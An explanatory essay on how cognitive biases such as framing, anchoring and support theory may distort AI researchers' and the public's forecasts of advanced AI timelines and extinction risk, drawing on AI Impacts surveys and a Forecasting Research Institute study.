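# Cognitive Biases in Expert Judgement about Advanced AI Risk

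## How can a judgement be called biased when nobody yet knows the truth?

Much of what governments, companies and the public hear about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is expert judgement. Survey researchers and journalists ask people who build or study AI systems how soon machines will match human ability, and how likely those machines are to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No society has lived through the arrival of such machines, so the experts must base their dates and percentages on technical knowledge, recent laboratory results and a good deal of intuition. Psychologists have found that people who make estimates of this kind tend to err in predictable directions, and they call these tendencies cognitive biases. The idea is hard to apply to AI risk because we normally detect errors by comparing estimates with the right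 answer, which nobody yet knows.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control events as humans do today, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would have as little success as a person trying to stop the US military. He added that he knew of no quantitative model that could yield a probability, and of no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases from which to take a frequency. Any number,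 he said, expresses someone's subjective opinion.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, had given an estimate in September. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, gives his personal estimate of the risk of extinction as ">10% within the next decade". He considered the risk from current models low and worried mainly about a future in which companies hand AI development over to AI systems. His own post, reproduced in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, referred to AI killing all humans, which is a narrower event than the AI takeover Christiano described, since some people might survive a takeover.

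Other well-known figures have given probabilities for different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory may use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas an ordinary listener compares it with a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

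### Bias and random error

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a standard of consistency or accuracy, like the error of a kitchen scale that always reads heavy. If a one-kilogram bag of flour weighs about 1,200 grams every time, averaging the readings will not help. Averaging does help with random error, as when the same bag weighs 980 grams, then 1,030, then 1,005.

Forecasters have random error too. Someone might answer 8% on Monday and 14% on Thursday without having learned anything in between, and careful experts admit that their estimates vary like this. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he would put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but added that he was not claiming to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". Surveying several hundred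 experts will average out most of this random error, but it won't remove a bias they share, and a larger sample will make the biased average look more precise.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) adopts a definition of cognitive bias on which people's mental representations are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". When a judgement is about a catastrophe that may or may not happen, there is no outcome yet to compare it with. Researchers can still check whether answers agree with one another, or they can wait for outcomes, though in practice they do this with easier questions than extinction.

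### Testing for consistency

Suppose a researcher divides a large number of experts at random into groups A and B, and gives each group a different version of the same question. Write *t* for the answer that the evidence best supports, which nobody knows, and *b*(A) and *b*(B) for the lean that each version produces. In large groups the random errors nearly cancel, so the two averages come to about *t* + *b*(A) and *t* + *b*(B). Now subtract:

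(*t* + *b*(A)) − (*t* + *b*(B)) = *b*(A) − *b*(B)

Subtracting one group's average answer from the other's cancels the unknown truth, *t*. If the difference is clearly not zero, at least one version of the question has moved answers away from what the evidence supports, and the researcher has established this without knowing *t*. But the difference doesn't show which answer is best supported. If group A averages 5% and group B 15%, the best-supported answer might be either of those, or 10%, or 40%. If both versions raise answers by ten points, there will be no gap, so experts can pass a consistency test and still be badly wrong.

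Bias can also be detected by comparing answers to two different questions, if logic requires one answer to be at least as high as the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a test that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983. At an international congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A separate group rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension. Yet the second group gave significantly higher probabilities. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, could be detected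 before anyone knew whether either event would happen.

Random assignment matters because experts already hold different views. If a researcher put one version of a question to people at an AI safety workshop and the other to engineers at a chip company, a gap between the average answers might only reflect what each group already believed. Random assignment spreads optimists, pessimists, academics and company staff roughly evenly across both groups, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would plausibly produce. A researcher could instead ask each person both versions, but many people would notice the resemblance and adjust their second answer to fit the first, which would hide the inconsistency the researcher was looking for.

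Even with good randomisation, a gap between answers to two versions of a question is evidence of bias only if the versions mean the same thing and carry the same information, which is hard to ensure. In September, Christiano put the risk for the coming year at 4%. Some ten weeks later, he said on a podcast that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", also for the coming year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The increase alone does not show bias, because he pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and forecasters should update on relevant evidence. The event had also changed, from "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in September to a takeover in November, and the year in question ended two months later.

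The number may not even have risen. Someone who still held the September figure of 4% could honestly have called it more like 10% than 1%, because 4% is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano also spoke in Toronto of "something like a coin flip", but that was his estimate only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. That 50% is a conditional probability, so it is not directly comparable with September's 15%, which already allows for people's efforts to prevent the disaster.

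Two logically equivalent descriptions can also convey different information. A surgeon who tells a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation states the same fact as one who says that one in ten die, but the patient may reasonably take the choice of words as a hint about the surgeon's opinion. In a survey on AI, a question that mentions a particular route to catastrophe may introduce it to respondents who had never considered it. If their estimates then rise, it is debatable whether the wording has biased or informed them.

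### Framing, order and anchors

Most experiments on expert judgement about AI concern a few effects. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same thing in different words. For example, shoppers may prefer mince labelled "90% lean" to the same mince labelled "10% fat".

An experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes, comes close to this pattern. One group rated their support for an airport safety measure that would save 150 lives, and another group rated a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives. Mean support, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 10.4 for the first measure and 13.6 for the second. The measures differ slightly, since 98% of 150 is 147, but this makes the result harder to excuse, because the measure that would save fewer lives got more support. The researchers' explanation was that 150 lives sounds vaguely good, with nothing to compare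 it to, while 98% is clearly near the top of its scale.

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence in which cases, questions or arguments appear. For example, a candidate's position on a ballot paper can matter because people tend to remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. Roy-Stang and Davies note that officials can cancel this out by systematically changing the order of the names. The effect cancels out across the electorate, although each voter still sees the names in a particular order.

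Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, shoppers bought more cans of soup when a supermarket sign read "Limit 12 per customer". In Tversky and Kahneman's classic laboratory version, published in 1974, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 15 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 15 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

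The subjects believed the wheel was random, so they had no reason to treat its number as evidence, and the experiment clearly meets the requirement of equal information. The case is less clear for an AI researcher who hears Hubinger's 10% before giving an estimate. Moving towards that figure might be sensible deference to a colleague with inside knowledge, anchoring, or both. Asking the researcher is unlikely to settle it, because in work that Yudkowsky cites, subjects typically denied that an irrelevant number had influenced them when the experiment showed that it had.

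Experts can also anchor on their own numbers. When researchers elicit a probability or date estimate, they commonly ask for a best guess first, then an upper and a lower bound. Yudkowsky argues that this order produces bounds that are too narrow, because the expert starts from the best guess, moves outwards until the values begin to sound improbable, and stops too soon. He notes that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a landmark in nuclear risk assessment, used this method.

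### Waiting for outcomes

The other way to detect bias is an accuracy test, in which researchers collect forecasts, wait, and compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36.

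A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Scores averaged over many events are more informative. If events of a certain type occur 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% will have an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while one who always says 60% will have an average of 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best in the long run by stating what they believe.

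Random error and bias both raise a Brier score, so a poor score alone does not reveal bias. To detect bias, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and check how often the events in each group occurred. Yudkowsky reports a study of this kind in which physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough. Where the physicians were most confident, they gave an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia, a large overestimate.

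He also cites seven internationally known geotechnical engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the misses had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But the misses were not independent, because all the engineers were judging the same embankment, and one piece of unusual clay could have thrown off every estimate. The physicians' results are much stronger evidence of overconfidence, but the engineers' case is closer to AI risk, where hundreds of experts may offer estimates of a single event.

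Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested for accuracy. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if a given decade passes safely, that outcome easily fits a forecast of 1% or 10% and does not rule out one of 50%. Researchers can score shorter-range forecasts, including some about AI progress that have already come due, but they must then assume that skill or bias on those questions carries over to extinction.

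The same limitation affects the choice of whom to ask. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the subject of the forecast, as Christiano and Hubinger have of AI. Such an expert may know a great deal about how AI systems fail but have no track record in forecasting. Researchers identify superforecasters by their record of accurate forecasts, but that record comes from questions that resolved quickly and seldom concerned anything unprecedented. Superforecasters also usually lack specialist knowledge.

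### From general psychology to AI

Yudkowsky's chapter is an early catalogue of biases that might distort judgements of global catastrophe. They include the conjunction fallacy, anchoring, overconfidence, hindsight bias (the sense that a known outcome was predictable all along) and scope neglect (the failure of concern to grow with the size of a problem). In the standard example of scope neglect, people said they would pay on average $80 in extra tax to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

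Applying these experiments to catastrophic risk requires an inference. Availability, for example, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Studies of flood plains suggest that people treat the worst flood they remember as a ceiling on future losses. Yudkowsky reasons that people may likewise underestimate the chance of human extinction, because nobody remembers one. The inference is plausible, and he words it cautiously. But the subjects in the catalogued experiments were often students, with some professionals such as the forecasting analysts, engineers and physicians, and their tasks had nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky himself wrote that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed, and that there should be one.

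In 2025, Roy-Stang and Davies set out to extend this work to advanced AI, with a longer list of biases and more recent research on remedies. They reviewed the literature, including Yudkowsky's list of biases and others from the study of project management and organisational change, and selected the biases that seemed relevant to AI safety. They then dropped those for which they found weaker evidence or no convincing example. For each remaining bias, they described how it might affect people's views of AI and its risks, what might reduce it, and how researchers could test whether it applies.

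Both works mostly extrapolate from general psychology, and neither measures the judgements of AI experts. A catalogue of biases also cannot show which way the experts lean. Roy-Stang and Davies note that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger of AI, and that someone who has seen many company advertisements about safe products may underrate it. They also note that psychologists have named more than 200 behavioural biases, some duplicates under different labels. A critic can therefore find a bias to explain away almost any estimate, high or low.

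Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases tend to notice them in their opponents. He advised showing first that the other person has the facts wrong, and only then discussing the psychology of the mistake.

The tests that Roy-Stang and Davies propose would be a start, though not all of them could establish a cause. One asks people to recall the first and latest times they heard about advanced AI, along with some in between, and rate each from negative to positive. If the first and last ratings best predicted present attitudes, that would suggest an order effect. But it might equally mean that people who now fear AI remember their early encounters with it as more negative than they were. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the order in which people receive information, and can test the effect of wording in the same way. The AI Impacts surveys, which put differently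 worded questions to randomly chosen groups of published AI researchers, come closest to such an experiment on experts.

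## How much does the wording of a question change AI researchers' forecasts?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 survey was by far the largest, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They answered questions about how quickly AI would progress and how it would affect humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The forecasts date from autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and should not be quoted as what researchers expect today.

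Old forecasts are still useful for testing consistency, because the test only compares answers to differently worded questions. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so self-selection alone cannot explain a gap between the groups, even though only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

### How three answers become a curve

The main question about timing was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave three pairs of a probability and a time, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 70% within 40.

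Three points leave most of the timeline blank, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%:

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. *k* sets the curve's shape, *θ* sets how far it stretches along the timeline, and Γ(*k*) makes it level off at 100%. The researchers choose the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to each person's three answers. They then average everyone's curves, year by year, and report when the average curve reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that was 2047.

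The method's gamma curves all reach 100% eventually, even if a respondent suspects that machines will never achieve the milestone. They also give probabilities for years far beyond any that the respondent considered.

Some respondents struggled with the task itself. The researchers threw out answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, which can't be right because a machine built by 2033 has also been built by 2043.

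### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Half of the respondents received the fixed-years framing and estimated how likely each milestone was to be reached by given years. For most milestones, these were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (For HLMI the last was 40, a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept so that results would stay comparable.) The other half received the fixed-probabilities framing and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of each milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

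Both halves were describing the same kind of curve, so answers in one format can be converted to the other. Suppose a researcher in the fixed-years half gives some milestone a 35% chance by year 20 and a 65% chance by year 50. A straight line between those points reaches 50% at year 35, and a gamma curve through them reaches it near year 33. If this researcher had been in the other half and was asked when the chance would reach 50%, a consistent answer would have been around year 35. An answer of year 17 would contradict the 35% given for year 20, because it implies at least a 50% chance by then.

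The two halves gave forecasts 17 years apart. In the fixed-years half, with 837 people, the average curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. In the fixed-probabilities half, with 875 people, it reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The fixed-probabilities group therefore considered HLMI more likely than not within 20 years, while the fixed-years group did not.

This 17-year gap is larger than the change in opinion the survey is best known for, which moved the combined forecast for HLMI 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. Wording doesn't explain that change, because both surveys used both framings, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures (34 years) was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022 (37 years). Comparing surveys is fairly safe if the wording stays the same, but it is much riskier to treat a date from one wording as what researchers believe.

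The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a framing effect in the same direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers and found that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened forecasts for HLMI by about 29%, after adjusting for region, seniority and citations. The estimate was only just statistically significant (*p* = .044), but the team saw framing effects in all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies.

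Grace and colleagues call the two framings logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on the curve. The difference in forecasts is about as close to a pure framing effect as research on AI experts has come. Respondents could take hints from the numbers in the question. One who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may infer that the survey team considers this the relevant period, and one who sees "90%" may infer that the team expects HLMI to arrive eventually. But a survey designer's choice of round numbers is poor evidence about the future of AI, and it would not justify doubling a forecast.

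Nobody has established why the wording changes forecasts. Respondents may anchor on the years given in the question. Or they may be reluctant to state high probabilities about something so uncertain, whatever year the question names, which would flatten their probability curves and make them reach 50% at a later year. Either explanation would fit the HLMI results.

### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

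Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a separate survey in late 2019, with some responses in early 2020. They used a different milestone, asking 289 machine learning researchers when machines would collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The fixed-probabilities framing again produced earlier dates. The article reports a 57% reduction in the forecast time to the milestone, but its regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale. Since *e*^(−0.57) is roughly 0.57, the forecast time was about 57% as long, a reduction of about 43%.

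Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to add that it would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. They tested many possible predictors of the forecasts, which makes it more likely that one would look important by chance. This warning matters less for framing than for the other predictors, because the 2016 survey had already suggested the direction of the effect. Still, the result is moderate evidence rather than a decisive replication.

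The same team also resurveyed participants from 2016, and 49 of them gave usable forecasts under the same framing as before. Those given fixed years had moved their forecasts later (*p* = .03), while those given fixed probabilities showed no clear change (*p* = .86). With so few people, this difference may be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that wording affects whether experts appear to have changed their minds.

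Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found no significant framing effect in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They randomised the same two framings and fitted a curve to each person's answers. The midpoints of these curves did not differ significantly between the framings (*p* = .882) in a test that pooled researchers and the public.

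The null result is somewhat surprising, because people in the fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues note that this may have led to earlier forecasts, which should have helped produce the usual gap. But the only fixed dates in the study were 2024, 2034 and 2100. The AI researchers' median answers were 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% around 2071. Researchers with fixed probabilities gave a median of 2050. The fitted curves may do better than a straight line, but any estimate still depends on assumptions about what people believe about those 66 years. The study shows that the framing effect does not appear reliably for every question about AI, but it is weak evidence on whether the effect on HLMI forecasts is real.

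### Which format is more trustworthy?

In 2016, Grace and colleagues looked in the forecasting literature for guidance on which framing is more accurate. They found nothing clear, so they averaged the results from the two instead of choosing one.

More recently, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people recruited online, who were not AI experts, to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble (*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a poster for a 2024 conference on judgement and decision making). In one format, people divided 100% among fixed ranges of values, much as AI researchers in the fixed-years framing attach probabilities to fixed dates. In the other, which resembles the fixed-probabilities framing, they named the values that they thought the true figure had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below.

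Zhu and colleagues scored the forecasts against what happened and checked whether the same people did well each time. When people completed the same format in the first and fifth surveys, the correlation between their two accuracy scores was .58 with fixed probabilities and .26 with fixed values. The fixed-probabilities format was thus better for identifying good forecasters. This is evidence that the format is reliable, but a reliable format can still produce consistently biased forecasts. The poster does not show that fixed probabilities yield more accurate forecasts, and the two formats' scores are not directly comparable because they used different scoring rules. Some people also gave values in an impossible order when the probabilities were fixed, which suggests that they had misunderstood the question. These results therefore give no reason to prefer 2040 to 2057.

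### Every task or every occupation

Answers differed much more between two questions that the AI Impacts team had expected to be nearly interchangeable. Most respondents forecast HLMI, while a smaller random group forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are when the average curve reached 50%.

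| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL dates come from fewer than 100 people in 2016 and about 200 in 2022, so the changes in them may not mean much. The 2023 date comes from 774 people, and the gap is still very large.

The difference is also in the wrong direction, because FAOL should arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier. An occupation such as surgery is either one complex task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems to follow that they can do everything a surgeon does. Grace and colleagues say that the difference would seem to be a framing effect insofar as both questions refer to the same event, but that they do not know what accounts for it.

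Respondents may have understood the questions differently. Based on their experience testing the questions, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same study, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may also have forecast when employers would replace human workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Respondents who made either assumption could give a later date for FAOL without contradicting themselves, and the gap would then reflect a misunderstanding rather than a bias.

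Answers about single jobs fit this explanation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a midpoint of 109 years for automating the job of AI researcher, against 30 years for HLMI. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 124 and 74 years. In 2023, the forecasts for AI researchers and surgeons were also later than the forecast for HLMI. So respondents expected automating a single occupation to take longer than automating every task. They must have either taken "every task" less than literally or failed to think of the hardest tasks when they answered.

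The questions asked before FAOL may have made the difference bigger. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and predicted when that would happen. Someone who has just predicted 2100 for mathematicians can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable by 2050. This would be an order effect, though perhaps a useful one, since machines can't do every job until they can do the hardest one. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask one random group the single-occupation questions before FAOL and another group after it, which the AI Impacts surveys did not do.

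A fourth difference was that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents who feared a world war or a collapse of research funding could have allowed for it only in their FAOL forecasts. But suppose researchers gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 if science continued undisturbed. To lower this to 50%, they would have to think that disruption had a 37.5% chance of preventing it, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. A few respondents may believe this, but it is hard to believe that it is the main explanation, particularly since the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

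The averaging method probably widens the gap too. At the 10% level, the two forecasts in 2023 were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The gap is larger at higher probabilities, as it would be if a sizeable minority thought full automation was centuries away. If four in ten respondents thought it would practically never happen, the average curve could not reach 50% until the other six were, on average, 83% sure, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. Respondents in the fixed-years half also gave no probabilities beyond year 50, so their contribution to a date like 2116 is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

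The HLMI–FAOL gap is weaker evidence of bias than the smaller gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in too many ways at once. But it matters more to anyone who uses the surveys, because a journalist could use the same survey to write that experts expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047 or by 2116.

### Three questions about extinction

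In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked different random groups three versions of a question about catastrophe. Every version began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version added a time limit at the end.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answering at least 10% |
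|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The average answer was a little lower when the question set a limit of 100 years. This is logically consistent, because a catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than one at any time.

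The answers to the question about control are more troubling. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; another is terrorists using AI to engineer a virus. The probability of catastrophe through loss of control therefore cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe from AI advances in general, yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Smaller groups showed the same pattern in 2022, giving medians of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

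The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Here, 47% of one group and 51% of the other answered at least 10%, and that small difference was enough to double the median. The means are a better guide. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error implied by the published figures, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wording seems to have shifted the average estimate of extinction risk by about a fifth, proportionally far less than it shifted the forecasts of HLMI.

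One candidate explanation is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which depends on how much evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* happens rather than its alternative *B* is

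*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose a respondent's support for "AI advances cause extinction" is 1 and their support for "they do not" is 19. The judged probability of extinction is 1/20, or 5%. If the words "human inability to control" remind the respondent of a vivid scenario and raise the support for extinction to 2, the probability becomes 2/21, or about 9.5%, even though the respondent has learned nothing about AI.

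The theory's central principle is that a broad description tends to receive less support than a list of the specific possibilities it contains, because people do not think of them all unprompted. This fits the survey reasonably well, but not fully, because respondents gave a single possibility a higher probability than the whole. That is a more extreme error, like that of the analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the invasion of Poland. Support theory applies here only if "future AI advances" brought so little to mind that one concrete route received more support. One could test the principle directly by asking some researchers for the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole and others for the separate probabilities of loss of control, deliberate misuse and all remaining routes, then checking whether the parts add up to more than the whole.

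Misreading, rather than bias, may also explain some of the answers. Some respondents may have taken the question to mean "if humans are unable to control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?". That conditional probability can properly be higher than the overall risk. The question does not contain the word "if", but it is worded as though the inability to control AI were a fact, and a hurried reader could miss the difference.

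Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. This mean was well below the means of 14% to 19% for the questions about extinction, even though the question took the arrival of HLMI for granted and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction. Support theory could explain the lower figure, since it holds that spelling out the four other outcomes increases the support for them. But the requirement that the answers add up to 100% may also have affected the result, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

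### A change that made no difference

Some changes of wording have little or no effect on the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. All of them saw a definition of such research with four examples, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret, and half also saw a fifth, about finding and reducing biases in AI models. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = .564), although the fifth example might have been expected to win over people who care about discrimination but not about extinction. An effect of more than about 0.15 standard deviations would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

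These respondents chose among five options, from "much less" to "much more", on a policy question about which many probably already had an opinion. When they forecast HLMI or extinction, they had to produce a number, and few had one ready. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This may be why wording affected those forecasts more, but the survey team did not test that explanation.

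## How much does the answer format change a stated probability of catastrophe?

Changing the wording of a question about extinction moved AI researchers' average answer by about a fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger shift among members of the public when it changed the answer format. In 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast and debated global risks. For comparison, it put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited through an online survey platform.

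The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the 1% for superforecasters and the 6% for domain experts reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also between the superforecasters (0.38%) and the AI experts (3%). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the survey in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and says his first thought was that he could have just asked random people on the internet.

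The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different format. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in X to state the risk as "1-in-X", a format usually called odds.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1-in-X, after examples | First median divided by second |
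|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts mix up the two rows, but the drop is nearly six orders of magnitude in both. The same people answered both times, which makes the drop more striking. The institute did not assign the formats at random, so something else could have changed between the two surveys, but no news could justify dividing an estimate by 750,000. The difference would also dominate most cost-benefit calculations. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

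People may use percentages loosely. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one commenter argued that we mostly see percentages when something has a 5% to 95% chance, such as a party winning an election, and odds when something is very unlikely, such as winning the lottery. A 0.1% chance of extinction therefore sounds low and a one-in-a-thousand chance sounds high, though they are equal. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, when a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%.

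Comparing medians can make the change look larger than comparing means would. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer 1 in 30 million and the other 40 answer 10%. The median is 1 in 30 million, but the mean is 4%. The typical graduate gave a far lower answer in the second survey, but the mean may have fallen much less.

The comparison between risks changed much less than the numbers themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to measure AI's share of the risk, but it suggests that people kept roughly the same view of how AI compares with other dangers while changing which numbers they considered small.

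### Format or examples?

The institute changed two things at once. People in the second survey answered in odds, and they had also just read a list that included some very rare events. Either change could have lowered the estimates. Probabilities this far apart are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each step down means a tenfold fall. The median for extinction from any cause fell from −1.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 0.05) to −7.2, a drop of 5.9 steps:

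5.9 = *F* + *E* + *I*

Here *F* is the drop the odds format alone would cause, *E* is the drop the examples alone would cause, and *I* is any extra effect of combining them. The survey gives only the total, so *F* might be 5 and *E* 0.9, or the other way round.

To separate them, researchers would need four randomly assigned groups:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentages** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
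| **1-in-X** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The difference between groups 1 and 3 gives *F*, and the difference between groups 1 and 2 gives *E*. The rest of the drop from group 1 to group 4 is *I*. The institute's two surveys correspond to groups 1 and 4.

One commenter under the announcement expected the examples to matter more than the format in such an experiment, while another expected the effect of odds to persist even with minimal examples. The first commenter proposed a test with two groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter more, the percentage group should give the lower estimates, and if the format matters more, the odds group should.

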